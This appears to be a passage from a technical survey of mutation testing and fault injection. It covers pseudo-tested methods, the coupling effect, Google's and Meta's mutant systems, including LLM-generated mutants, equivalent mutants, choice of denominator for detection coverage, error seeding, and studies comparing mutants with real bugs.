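Every project had pseudo-tested methods, which made up 2,540 of the 28,808 methods analysed, or 9%. The share ranged from 1% to 46% between projects; Niedermayr's team had earlier found 6% to 53%. Projects with higher code coverage tended to have fewer pseudo-tested methods (the correlation was −0.67), so coverage is somewhat informative about a project as a whole. But it is a poor guide to how well any particular method is tested, since the tests had executed all 2,540 pseudo-tested methods.

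Vera-Pérez and colleagues then examined why the tests had missed such drastic changes. One test in the Apache Commons IO library covered a class that sends the same data to two destinations, and it checked that both had received the same thing. When the researchers deleted the writing code, both received nothing, so the test passed. In Amazon's software kit for Java, the assertion was inside code that the tested method was supposed to call, so it never ran when the researchers emptied the method. A test in Apache Commons Codec had no assertion, and when the researchers added one, it exposed a mistake in the test's data. The maintainers of all these projects accepted the corrections.

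In all 21 projects, the tests killed a much smaller share of ordinary mutants in pseudo-tested methods than in other methods, which confirmed that the pseudo-tested methods were weakly tested. The share was never zero, mainly because some mutants crash the program, and a crash makes a test fail even without an assertion. In one method of the jsoup library, the tests killed all 69 mutants through crashes, but still passed when the researchers deleted the method's contents. A high mutation score can therefore overstate how much the tests check.

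Developers from three of the projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the researchers and considered only 30 worth the effort of writing better tests.

### Competent programmers and the coupling effect

Killing mutants is useful only if it leads to tests that catch real bugs. Two assumptions connect mutants to real bugs. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, and the coupling effect is that tests that detect simple faults also tend to detect complex ones.

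*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) uses the competent programmer hypothesis in an argument by elimination. The argument assumes that either the program or some program close to it is correct. If the program gives the right answers on a set of tests, and every nearby program that isn't equivalent to it gives a different answer on at least one of them, then those nearby programs are all wrong and the original must be correct.

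The argument is valid, but its first premise may be false. The four tests prove that the programmer wrote the right alert rule if the company wanted one of the five versions in the table. But if it wanted a threshold of 7%, the programmer's rule is wrong and still passes all four tests.

Omissions are even harder to catch. Suppose the website goes down so completely that no requests reach it. The rule then divides zero by zero and, depending on the programming language, either crashes or stays silent during the outage. The programmer needed to add a line to handle this case. All four mutants alter the existing line, so none would prompt a tester to try an input with no requests. Real fixes are also not always small. In a set of 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google, the median fix touched 46.5 lines, although a fix may include unnecessary edits.

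Even if the correct program is close to the written one, the two may differ in several places, and there are far too many combinations of changes to try. The coupling effect allows testers to use mutants with only one change. Budd and colleagues treat it as a question of whether a set of tests that distinguishes a program from its simplest mutants also distinguishes it from the larger set of nearby programs.

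In the first experiment, in 1978, Lipton and Sayward took a short program called FIND and a set of tests that killed all its single-change mutants. The tests also killed a sample of mutants with two, three or four changes. In 1992 Offutt extended the experiment to all the two-change mutants and added two more programs, MID and TRITYP. Jia and Harman report that tests designed for single changes killed over 99% of the mutants with two or three changes.

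The alert rule shows why this is plausible. A combination of faults escapes only if the faults hide one another on every test. With 1 error in 100, the multiplication and "less than" mutants each make the rule fire wrongly. With both changes, the rule fires only if 100 is less than 0.05, so the faults cancel out and it correctly stays silent. But with 60 errors in 100 it stays silent when it should fire, and that test catches the combination. Two or more of the four changes can be combined in seven ways (a rule can't contain both "at least" and "less than"), and the four tests kill all seven.

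Later theory supports this. Wah modelled a program as a set of functions on a finite domain of size n and found that single-change mutants survive at an average rate of about 1/n and two-change mutants at about 1/n². With n = 100, about one in 100 single-change mutants would survive, compared with one in 10,000 two-change mutants.

Budd and colleagues proved a stronger result for decision tables, which list rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take these actions". A rule may require a condition to be true or false, or ignore it. Each mutant changes one rule so that a condition it ignored must now be true, or must now be false. Under certain assumptions, tests that kill all these mutants distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. A table with 20 conditions has over a million possible inputs, but if it has ten rules, 400 tests are always enough.

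One assumption is that no two rules call for the same actions, so a tester can tell from the output which rule applied. Without this assumption, Budd and colleagues give an example of two tables with four conditions each that agree on eight of the sixteen possible inputs. Those eight inputs kill every mutant of the first table, yet the two tables give different results on another input. The coupling effect is therefore a tendency that can fail, even in very simple programs.

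The experimental evidence behind the "over 99%" figure is also limited. FIND, MID and TRITYP are tiny programs. Offutt defined a complex mutant as one with more than one simple change. Jia and Harman distinguish the hypothesis about complex mutants from the broader one about complex faults, and the experiments support only the hypothesis about mutants. A programmer who has misunderstood what the customer wants may write a program that differs from a correct one by far more than two or three symbols, and combining mutations doesn't show whether the tests would catch that mistake.

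### Mutants in code review at Google

For decades mutation testing was mostly an academic pursuit. It was difficult for Google because the company had about two billion lines of code and already ran more than 500 million tests a day, and mutation testing meant running tests again on mutants.

As Petrović and colleagues describe, Google gave up on calculating a score for the whole codebase because it would have taken too much computation and developers wouldn't have known what to do with the result. Instead, when a developer submits a change for review, the system mutates only the changed lines that tests already execute, with at most one mutant per line. It shows some of the surviving mutants to the developer and reviewers as comments on the code. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a test, and anyone who thinks the mutant is pointless can click "Not useful".

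At first developers judged 85% of the mutants unproductive. Some were equivalent to the original program, but many were changes that a test could catch but that were not worth testing for. For example, a mutant might change the initial capacity of a list from 64 items to 16. The list grows as needed, so the program gives the same results. A test that required 64 would only hinder the next person who adjusted the number.

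Google's engineers turned this feedback into more than a hundred rules about which code not to mutate, such as logging statements. In a sample of 5,000 changes, traditional mutation would have produced a median of 820 mutants per change. Limiting the system to one mutant per line cut this to 77, and the suppression rules cut it to 7. The share of mutants that developers judged productive eventually rose from 15% to 89%. This share is based on explicit feedback from developers who clicked, which covered only about 3% of the 2.1 million mutants shown.

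A companion study, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), examined whether the mutants led to better tests. It compared 446,604 files whose developers saw mutants with about 3.4 million files from projects that used only code coverage, counting how many separate blocks of test code developers edited with each change. In the mutation group, the average rose with the number of times developers had already seen mutants in the file (rank correlation 0.9), while in the coverage group it fell slightly (−0.24). During a review, the median change gained one edited block of test code in the mutation group and none in the coverage group.

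Project teams chose whether to use mutation testing, so those that did may already have cared more about testing. Petrović and colleagues checked and rejected several other explanations, such as larger changes or an effort to raise code coverage. The correlation of 0.9 describes averages at each level of exposure, so individual files may have varied a great deal.

Mutants also became less likely to survive as files accumulated exposure (−0.50). This is weaker evidence that the tests had improved, because developers might just have become good at killing mutants after years of looking at them. The researchers therefore compared mutants with real bugs. They found that for 70% of the 1,502 high-priority bugs, the system would have shown a surviving mutant that the test accompanying the fix later killed.

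### Mutants written by language models at Meta

Google's system makes mutants by rule, so it can't aim at a particular kind of mistake. In late 2024 Meta tried having a large language model write the mutants instead. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe the tool, ACH, and its use on privacy faults. ACH gave the model a piece of code, its existing tests and an example of an earlier privacy bug, with instructions to introduce a similar one. ACH used a second prompt to check whether the altered code behaved differently, and a third to generate a test that would pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

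Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) from products including Instagram and WhatsApp. The model produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed all the existing tests. About a quarter differed only trivially from the original. In others, the only change was a new comment marking a bug that did not exist. After filtering, 4,660 mutants remained, and from these ACH produced 571 new tests, each of which killed a mutant that no existing test could.

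Of the 571 tests, 277 executed only lines that the old tests had already executed, so a tool that kept only tests that raised code coverage would have discarded nearly half of them. Engineers on Messenger and WhatsApp reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. The exercise was meant to produce tests relevant to privacy. Of the tests the engineers rated for this, they judged only 36% relevant, but they found many of the others useful for edge cases. Messenger engineers accepted 90% of the tests they reviewed and WhatsApp engineers 56%, a difference that Foster and colleagues suspect reflects the two teams' habits.

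Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) presents ACH as an answer to the old objections that mutants are too numerous, too unrealistic and require too many resources to run. Targeting does reduce the number of mutants. The 571 tests are also guaranteed to kill their mutants, which anyone can verify by running them. But the mutants may not resemble the privacy bugs that Meta's programmers will introduce in the future.

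When a tool writes tests to kill mutants, the mutation score is a less independent measure of those tests. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes MUTGEN, which tells a model which mutants have survived and prompts it to try again. MUTGEN reached scores of 89.5% and 89.1% on two collections of Java programming exercises, ahead of an established test generator. Some of that lead presumably comes from having the mutants as a target. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) goes further and pits one model that writes mutants against another that writes tests. If both models miss the same kind of mistake, neither will plant it or test for it, and the score will still look good.

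Meta has since used mutants to look for real bugs in newly written code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a proposed change to the code. A model infers what the change is meant to do and how somebody might get it wrong. It then plants those mistakes in copies of the old version to make mutants, and writes tests that pass on the old version but fail on the mutants. The system runs these tests on the proposed change. If one fails, the programmer may have made one of the predicted mistakes.

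Such a test failed on 7.9% of the changes, compared with 1.6% when the mutation tool had no information about the change. But a test can also fail because the programmer altered the program's behaviour on purpose, which is a false alarm. Rules and further language models filtered out the less promising failures, and the team contacted engineers about 41 of the rest. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The engineers did not confirm the other 33, but they said dismissing an alarm took only a few minutes.

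Eight of the 41 alarms were right, but to estimate detection coverage, Becker and colleagues would also need to know how many bugs were in the changes that raised no alarm.

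## Faults that no detector should be expected to catch

Detection coverage is the number of faults the detector caught divided by the number it should have caught. The first number is usually easy to count. The second may be far smaller than the number of faults planted, because some planted faults have no effect, and a detector that doesn't report them has made no mistake. Mutation testers and hardware engineers both ran into this problem.

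### Equivalent mutants

No test can kill an equivalent mutant, because it behaves exactly like the original program on every input.

The "at least" mutant of the alert rule differs from the original only at an error rate of exactly 5%. If the monitoring system always gives the rule batches of 30 requests, that rate cannot occur, because it would require 1.5 errors. With one error the rate is 3.3% and neither version fires, and with two it is 6.7% and both fire. The mutant is then equivalent to the original and no test can kill it, although the rule itself has not changed. If the company later switches to batches of 40, two errors make exactly 5%, and a test can kill the mutant again.

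A tester may have to read code far from a mutation to judge the mutant. *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants* (Schuler and Zeller, 2012) gives an example from XStream, a Java library that converts objects to XML. The mutation makes a check of a formatting setting succeed even when the setting is off, which looks like an obvious bug. But the program reaches this check only when a certain variable is true, and the one line that makes it true runs only if the setting is on, so the check would have succeeded without the mutation.

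No tool can identify every equivalent mutant because, as Jia and Harman explain, program equivalence is undecidable. The result for mutants goes back to a 1982 paper by Budd and Angluin. For any program P that needs no input, we can write a larger program that runs P, discards its output and then prints 0, and a mutant that prints 1 instead. If P finishes, the two versions print different numbers. If P runs for ever, neither prints anything, so they are equivalent. A tool that always recognised equivalent mutants could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

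A tool can still be right much of the time. For the rule with 30 requests, it could try all 31 possible numbers of errors. Jia and Harman describe a method by Offutt and Pan that lists the conditions an input must meet to kill the mutant and checks them for a contradiction. The method recognised 48% of the equivalent mutants in 11 programs.

People have to judge the rest, which is slow. Schuler and Zeller examined 20 surviving mutants from each of seven Java programs, and counted a mutant as killable only once they had written a test that killed it. Of the 140 mutants, 63 (45%) were equivalent. The average judgement took 14 minutes 28 seconds, and the slowest 130 minutes. Surviving mutants that changed data were more often equivalent than those that changed the program's flow. For example, 56% of those with an altered numerical constant were equivalent, compared with 17% of those with a reversed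 condition.

Schuler and Zeller estimate that only about 7% of all mutants, killed and surviving, are equivalent. The share among survivors is much higher because tests can kill only mutants that aren't equivalent. Suppose a program has 1,000 mutants, of which 70 are equivalent. If the tests kill 800, then 70 of the 200 survivors are equivalent, or 35%. If better tests kill 900, the share rises to 70%. With perfect tests, every survivor would be equivalent, so examining survivors to find gaps in the tests would be a waste of time.

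### Dormant faults and masked errors

A planted hardware fault may also have no effect, either because it is never activated or because the error it causes is masked, meaning it disappears before it affects the output.

When the purpose is to measure coverage of errors, Arlat and colleagues call a run "non-significant" if the injected fault is never activated, so they left such runs out of the Delta-4 results. Those runs stay in if the purpose is to measure coverage of injected faults.

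Unlike an equivalent mutant, which is harmless on every input, a dormant fault may still cause harm later. For example, a memory cell that no program used during a five-minute run may hold someone's bank balance next week. An error that only seems to have been masked may also cause harm later.

Masking happens in software too. Suppose a mutant of the alert rule divides by the number of requests plus one. With batches of 30, it calculates the wrong rate whenever there is at least one error. But one error gives 3.2% and two give 6.5%, so the mutant fires on the same batches as the original. A tester who compares only the alerts must call this mutant equivalent. Under weak mutation, which compares internal states, it is a fault that a test can and should expose. Foster and colleagues used the weak standard when they checked Meta's mutants by hand, partly because it takes a lot of work to show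 that an error is masked on every path to the output.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose an experimenter injects 1,000 faults into a computer. Of these, 400 are never activated, and another 200 cause errors that are masked. The remaining 400 cause errors that will spoil the output unless something intervenes. The detector fires on 360 of these 400 and on none of the other 600.

| Faults counted | Detection rate | Question answered |
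|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 injected | 36% | If a fault of this kind occurs, how likely is an alarm during the run? |
| The 600 that caused errors | 60% | If the computer's internal state goes wrong, how likely is an alarm? |
| The 400 with errors that threatened the output | 90% | If users are about to get a wrong result, how likely is an alarm? |

All three percentages are correct. Someone planning a campaign needs the 36% to work out how many faults to inject for a given number of detections. But it is a poor measure of the detector because it depends heavily on what else the computer is doing. If a busier test program activated all 1,000 faults, and masking and detection stayed in the same proportions, the figure would rise to 60% with no change to the detector.

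The 60% figure is right for a detector meant to find corrupted data whether or not anyone is about to use it. The 90% figure is right for one meant to protect users, though it rests on 400 trials rather than 1,000, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93%. A buyer who sees 60% from one manufacturer and 90% from another might be comparing identical detectors.

The experimenter also has to decide which faults count without regard to whether the detector fired. Suppose an engineer goes through the 40 misses, decides that 20 would have done no harm, and removes them. Coverage rises to 360 out of 380, or 95%, but some of the 360 detected errors might have been harmless too, and nobody has checked those. Mutation testers can safely limit this check to the surviving mutants, because a killed mutant can't be equivalent, but a hardware detector can raise an alarm for a harmless error.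 If the experimenter can repeat the faults exactly, it is fairer to rerun all of them with the detector's response switched off and see which ones spoil the output.

### Mutants that are not worth catching

Google's system for showing mutants to programmers also leaves out many mutants that a test could kill. The suppression rules that Petrović and colleagues describe fall mainly into two groups.

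Some rules remove equivalent mutants. In Java, the size of a collection is never negative, so changing "size equals 0" to "size is at most 0" has no effect. Another rule covers caches, which store the answers to earlier calculations. Without its cache, a program gives the same answers more slowly. Whether that makes the mutant equivalent depends on what counts as behaviour. A test that checks only answers can't detect the difference, but a test with a time limit or an alert on slow responses might.

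Other rules remove mutants that a test could kill but that aren't worth a test. The first of these covered logging, time settings and configuration flags. The researchers estimate that they brought most of the improvement, raising the share of mutants that developers found productive to about 80%. The share eventually reached 89%.

Many of the rules are guesses. The logging rule, for example, suppresses mutants in any call to a function whose name starts with "log". Petrović and colleagues checked 100 pieces of code that it had marked and found 99 marked correctly and one doubtful. Other rules use full type information and are provably safe, but the guesses did more to improve what developers saw.

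Google suppresses mutants in lines that add 1 to a monitoring counter, because tests for them are easy to write and mostly unwelcome. This may well be sensible during code review, but such mutants can be very good tests of an alert. An alert rule that divides errors by requests depends on these counters, and if the line that counts errors disappears, the rule won't fire during any outage.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

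Judging by hand whether a mutant is equivalent takes a quarter of an hour, so several teams have tried using language models instead. A model's precision is the share of the mutants it labels equivalent that really are, and its recall is the share of the equivalent mutants that it finds.

At Meta, Foster and colleagues compared their model's verdicts on equivalence with a manual check of 381 mutants. The model's precision was 0.79 and its recall 0.47, counting "unsure" as a verdict of equivalence. Precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96 after they added a simple program that discarded copies identical to the original and removed comments inserted by the mutant-writing model. Foster and colleagues don't credit the model that judged equivalence with the improvement. Most of the equivalent mutants were trivially equivalent, and the human checker had to think hard about only 10 of the 381.

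Low precision would have been worse for Meta than low recall. If the judge wrongly discards a killable mutant, Meta loses the test that the mutant might have led to. If the judge misses an equivalent mutant, the system wastes some computing time trying to kill it, but no engineer has to look at it, because engineers review only tests that have killed a mutant.

Foster and colleagues also say that their model writes more equivalent mutants than rule-based tools do, 25% against a typical 10% to 15%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 25% is a share of the mutants that survived Meta's existing tests, while the 10% to 15% is a share of all mutants. Schuler and Zeller found that 45% of the surviving mutants from a rule-based tool were equivalent.

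Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran a harder trial in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, testing 13 models on mutants from Java and C programs. The best on Java was UniXCoder, a small model that the researchers trained further on 1,652 labelled examples. It reached 94% precision and 82% recall, and took about 0.04 seconds per mutant. GPT-4, given only a written instruction, reached 67% precision and 54% recall.

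These percentages aren't comparable with Meta's, because Shu and colleagues average each measure over the equivalent and the non-equivalent mutants. On that scale, a model that always answered "not equivalent" would have a recall of 50%, and GPT-4 did barely better. However, this was a version from June 2023, so its result is weak evidence of what current models could do. UniXCoder's result may overstate its ability, because the researchers divided the mutants at random. The model had therefore trained on other mutants of the same 19 programs, and it might do worse on a program that wasn't in its training data.

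### When redundancy absorbs the fault

Redundancy makes it harder to decide whether a detector should catch a fault. Suppose a website runs on two servers, either of which can carry all the traffic. If one fails at three in the morning and the other takes over without any user noticing, should an alert fire?

Many engineers who run online services don't think every fault should trigger an alert. They prefer to alert on symptoms, such as failed requests or slow pages, rather than on causes, such as a dead server or a full disk. Symptoms are what affect users, and there are only a few to measure, whereas the possible causes are too many to list. An alert on failed requests will also fire for a cause that nobody foresaw. In a large service, something is always broken. With 1,000 servers that each fail once in three years, one fails nearly every day on average, and an engineer who is woken for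 every failure will soon stop taking alerts seriously.

The counterargument is that a symptom alert can fire only once the last spare has failed. Suppose each of the two servers fails on average once in 1,000 days, independently of the other. The first failure comes after 500 days on average. If nobody notices it, the other server lasts another 1,000 days on average, so the site stays up for 1,500 days, compared with 1,000 for a single server. If an alert fires and somebody replaces the failed server within about a day, the site goes down only if the other server fails during that day. The average time to an outage is then about 500,000 days. Real servers share power supplies and software bugs, so the true gain is smaller, but nearly all of it depends on somebody finding out about the first failure.

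Dormant faults raise the same difficulty in a worse form, because they have no visible sign such as a dead server. Arlat and colleagues' model of a duplicated computer for railway signalling includes a state in which both computers contain a dormant fault. When the next activity brings out both errors at once, they count the result as a catastrophic failure. Only a test that exercises the idle parts would find the first fault in time.

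By this arithmetic, an alert on lost redundancy is worthwhile, but it needn't wake anybody. If the engineer doesn't read the message until morning and the repair takes a day and a half instead of a day, the average time to an outage falls from about 500,000 days to about 333,000, which is still very long. A sensible arrangement is to page an engineer immediately for failed requests and to send a message for working hours when a spare is lost. Some absorbed faults need only a log entry. For example, if a stray particle flips one bit and the other copies outvote it, the system is as well protected afterwards as before.

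An alert's purpose also determines how to score an experiment on it. Suppose a team shuts down one of the two servers 20 times, and no alert fires. An alert meant to detect lost redundancy has missed all 20 faults. The shutdowns don't count as misses, or even as trials, for the rule that fires when more than 5% of requests fail, because no requests failed. The team has to make requests fail to test that rule.

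## Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Suppose a detector has caught 80% of the faults that an experimenter planted. Whether it will also catch about 80% of real faults depends on representativeness, or how closely the planted faults match real ones. They can match in three respects:

- Kind. The experimenter plants the same sorts of mistake or breakdown that occur in practice.
- Frequency. Each sort makes up the same share of the planted faults as of the real ones.
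- Difficulty. The detector is as likely to catch a planted fault as a real one.

A detection rate measured on planted faults applies to real faults only if the two are equally hard to detect, at least on average. Matching the kind and frequency of real faults makes this more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose programmers sometimes mistype the threshold in the alert rule that should fire when more than 5% of requests fail, and a tester plants mistyped thresholds exactly as often. The tester always changes 0.05 to 0.5, while the programmers' mistakes are closer to 0.07. A test with 10 failures in 100 requests then catches every planted fault and none of the real ones.

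Planted faults can give an accurate detection rate even if they don't resemble real ones. Aerosol from a can is very different from the smoke of a smouldering mattress, but it can still be used to test smoke alarms if it sets off the same share of them. Comparing two detectors is easier than estimating how often either will catch real faults. If the planted faults are too easy for both, both scores will be too high, but the better detector may still score higher.

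### Error seeding

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed using planted faults to estimate how many bugs a program contains. Somebody plants 100 faults in the program, and testers who don't know where they are go looking for bugs. Suppose they find 80 of the planted faults and 40 real ones. If they have found 80% of the real faults too, the program had 50 to begin with, and 10 are still there. In general,

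real faults in all ≈ real faults found × (planted faults / planted faults found)

Biologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark some fish, put them back, and see what share of the next catch has marks. This works if marked fish are as easy to catch as unmarked ones, just as Mills's method works if planted faults are as easy to find as real ones. The table shows what the same results would mean if they weren't.

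| Share of real faults the testers actually find | Real faults in all | Still in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 42 | 2 |
| 80% (Mills's assumption) | 50 | 10 |
| 60% | 67 | 27 |
| 40% | 100 | 60 |

In every row, the testers find 80 planted faults and 40 real ones, so they can't tell from the experiment which row they are in. Planting more faults doesn't help, because it would reduce only the sampling error, which is already fairly small. The 95% confidence interval for finding 80 out of 100 is 71% to 87%, which by itself would move the estimate of 50 real faults only to between 46 and 56.

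If the planted faults are too easy to find, the estimate is falsely reassuring. This is a reasonable worry, because programmers usually run their code and fix the obvious bugs before testers see it. Planted faults haven't gone through that process, so they may be easier to find than the real faults that remain.

### Mutants compared with real bugs

Researchers often use mutants in place of real bugs to compare testing methods, though mutation testers don't normally use them to count bugs. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) examined this practice by comparing the share of mutants that sets of tests killed with the share of real faults that the same tests detected. They found no difference of practical importance. Hand-planted faults, however, seemed harder to detect than real ones, which would make Mills's formula overestimate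 the number of real faults. If testers catch 80% of real faults but only 50% of hand-planted ones, 40 real finds would lead them to estimate 80 real faults instead of 50.

The comparison with real faults used very little code. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* that only one of the eight programs had real faults. This was Space, which had 38 faults in 5,905 lines of C. When Namin and Kakarla later repeated the experiment on Space with a different mutation tool, they found only a weak correlation between the mutation score and the detection of real faults.

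Just and colleagues therefore assembled a much larger collection from five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines. They started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They kept a fix only if the bug had made some test fail and the fix made that test pass, and they removed unrelated edits. This left 357 real faults, which they compared with about 230,000 mutants.

For each fault, the researchers took the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. If mutants can stand in for the fault, adding that test should kill at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. It did for 73% of the faults. (At Google, Petrović and colleagues got a similar figure, 70%, for high-priority bugs.)

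Added code coverage explains part of this. When the new test ran code that no earlier test had run, it killed 28 additional mutants on average, but almost any test of that code would have killed some. When it ran no new code, it killed only two more on average, and 40% of such tests killed no additional mutants.

For the other 95 faults (27%), no exposing test killed any additional mutant. The researchers reviewed these by hand and judged that better versions of existing mutation operators would have covered 25 of them. In one of the 25, the programmer had searched a name for its first dot instead of its last. Another seven would have needed new operators. They could think of no suitable operator for the remaining 63, or 17% of all the faults. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had rewritten or modified it. In seven, the developers had fixed the fault by deleting code,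 which no small change to the correct version would put back.

Some of the 63 involved very little code. One program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and testing whether the product was zero. This works in school arithmetic, but a computer stores each number in limited space, so a large product can overflow. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 times 65,536 comes out as 0. The fix checks each number separately. No standard mutation operator would turn the corrected line back into the faulty one.

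### A matching mutant and a predictive score

The 73% figure means that for most bugs, the test that exposes the bug also kills at least one mutant. It does not mean that the mutation score predicts how many real bugs a set of tests will catch, because the score depends on all the mutants, and most of them may have nothing to do with a given bug.

The 2014 study used 230,000 mutants and 357 faults, or about 640 mutants per fault. At that ratio, if a test added to a suite catches a fault and kills two more mutants, the suite's mutation score rises by about 0.3 percentage points. Another suite could easily kill 50 more mutants than this one and still miss the fault.

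The experiment also tested the relationship in only one direction. It showed that tests that expose the bug usually kill some new mutant, but a tester who works from surviving mutants needs to know that a test written to kill the mutant will also expose the bug. If a programmer mistypes the alert rule's threshold as 0.07, the test that exposes the bug also kills the 0.5 mutant, so by the study's measure the bug has a matching mutant. But a tester trying to kill that mutant may well test with 10 errors in 100, which would not expose the bug.

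Just and colleagues examined the predictive claim separately, using 35,141 automatically generated sets of tests. For 194 of the faults, some sets caught the fault and some missed it. The sets that caught it tended to have higher mutation scores. Running more code didn't fully explain this, because the difference was still statistically significant for 182 of the 194 faults when the researchers compared sets using only mutants in code that both ran. In four of the five programs, the mutation score also correlated more strongly with catching the fault than code coverage did.

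But they didn't control for the number of tests. A set of 500 tests will generally kill more mutants and catch more bugs than a set of 50, so the two could be correlated even if mutants had little in common with real bugs. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the correlation was due to the number of tests in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* They used 231 of the same Java faults and added 68 from four C programs. For each fault, they pooled all the available tests, drew 10,000 random sets of varying sizes, and then drew 10,000 sets at each of a series of fixed sizes.

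When the test sets varied in size, most of the correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75, in line with the 2014 results. When size was fixed, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. Even with a correlation of 0.20, using mutation score to predict which of two equally large sets would catch a given bug would be little better than guessing.

The same study found that test sets with very high scores were nevertheless better at catching bugs. The researchers compared the top-scoring 10% of sets with random sets of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top sets were on average 11 percentage points more likely to catch a Java fault and 46 points more likely to catch a C fault. There was no significant improvement for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults.

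To find out why the correlations were so weak, Papadakis and colleagues measured how similarly each mutant and the real fault behaved, using a coefficient that amounts to

similarity = tests that catch both / √(tests that catch the fault × tests that kill the mutant)

The similarity is 1 if exactly the same tests catch the fault and the mutant, and 0 if no test catches both. If 10 tests catch the fault and 40 tests, including those 10, kill the mutant, the similarity is 10/√(10 × 40), or 0.5. This mutant is much easier to detect than the fault. For half of the faults, the most similar mutant scored at least 0.9, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5.

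So the mutants usually include a good imitation of a bug, along with a great many poor ones, which reconciles the two results. A tester who kills nearly all the mutants will probably kill the good imitation too, and is then likely to catch the bug. A tester who kills 70% can't tell from the score whether the good imitation was among them. Knowing in advance which mutants are the good ones would help, but the researchers identified them by comparing them with bugs they already knew about.

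### Should the number of tests be held constant?

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, replied that researchers should not hold the number of tests constant in this way. They object to treating test set size as a confounding variable, an outside influence that creates a misleading correlation. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on the 2014 study.

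They argue from how people write tests. A developer may write one test for each function or each way of using the program, so more thorough testing normally means more tests. Adding a test can never reduce the number of mutants killed or bugs caught. Namin and Andrews had earlier found that large test sets with low scores and small ones with high scores were practically unattainable. Drawing thousands of test sets of the same size at random from a pool therefore produces comparisons that no developer would ever face.

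This objection seems right for a developer deciding whether to use mutation testing. If surviving mutants prompt her to write 30 more tests and those tests catch a bug, the mutants have been useful, and subtracting the effect of the added tests would remove most of that benefit. The correlations may also be low because random test sets of equal size from one pool often have similar mutation scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

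But the developer might have done just as well by writing 30 tests without looking at any mutants. Chen and colleagues accept that this is a real question. When they built sets of tests for the 231 Java faults, the sets that killed every mutant were more likely to catch the bug than the sets that only ran all the code, but they were also much larger. Chen and colleagues prefer to account for size without forcing the sets to be the same size.

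The dispute has limited bearing on projecting a detection rate, because a correlation, whether 0.7 or 0.1, shows only whether a better score goes with better detection. It doesn't show that tests killing 80% of mutants also catch 80% of bugs, and Mills's formula works only if the two percentages agree. Of these studies, only the one from 2005 reported that they did, for one small program.

### Injecting software faults into working systems

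Researchers who inject faults into computers came to the same problem later, because for a long time they mostly imitated broken hardware. A stuck wire or a flipped bit is fairly simple to imitate, but a bug is harder because it consists of wrong code and may have complicated effects. As a shortcut, researchers usually altered memory or registers while the program ran and hoped the result resembled the effects of a bug.

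In *An Experimental Comparison of Fault and Error Injection*, Christmansson, Hiller and Rimén compared bugs planted in source code with errors injected while the program ran. They tested the computer that controls a runway barrier, which stops an aircraft by braking a cable caught by the aircraft's hook. They simulated the aircraft and the barrier, and ran eight landings with different weights and speeds. In one series they planted 200 bugs in the source code, one at a time, such as a wrong assignment or check. In another they left the code unchanged and injected 675 different errors, including delays and flipped bits in memory and registers, repeating each error every eight milliseconds.

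Generating all 675 errors took two and a half minutes, while the planted bugs took nearly two minutes each, or about six hours in all. The aircraft stopped normally in about 52% of the runs with a planted bug and about 55% of those with errors in memory, but in only about 17% of those with errors in registers. Testing only with register errors would therefore have shown far more failures than these bugs produce.

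The researchers also tried to work out, for each of the 200 bugs, exactly which wrong value it would first put into the processor, and when. Injecting that value at the right moment should reproduce the bug without changing the code. They managed this for 185 of the 200, but it took as long as planting the bug itself. (They didn't run these injections, on the assumption that the results would be the same.)

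The experiment supports only limited conclusions about detectors, for two reasons. The target had no mechanisms for handling faults, so the experiment compared failures, and a detector might respond quite differently to a bug and an error that lead to the same failure. The bugs were also imitations of real ones. They were simple, single-statement mistakes, and Christmansson and colleagues sampled them uniformly from 991 possible locations because they didn't know how often each type occurred in practice.

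In 2000, Madeira, Costa and Vieira compared injected errors with real bugs. They found that injection tools could imitate some simple bugs, such as a wrong value or a wrong check, but not a substantial class of others, particularly those involving a wrong algorithm or a missing function. In the 2014 study of mutants, there were also bugs that no operator could reproduce, and wrong algorithms were the largest group of them.

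Duraes and Madeira responded in 2006 by collecting real bugs from programs in use. They sorted the bugs by what the programmer had left out or got wrong, and turned the most common types into mutation operators. In effect, they brought mutation testing's central technique into fault injection, but they used it for a different purpose, to see how the rest of a running system behaves when one component is faulty. Their operators worked on compiled machine code, so an experimenter could use them on software whose source was unavailable.

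Operators drawn from real bugs make planted faults realistic in kind, and counting the bugs makes them realistic in frequency, but the faults can still be easier or harder to detect than real ones. In 2013, Natella and colleagues planted such faults in real systems and ran the systems' ordinary tests, which repeatedly caught many of them. Developers would have found real bugs that conspicuous before release. The researchers therefore proposed removing the easy faults and keeping those that the tests tend to miss.

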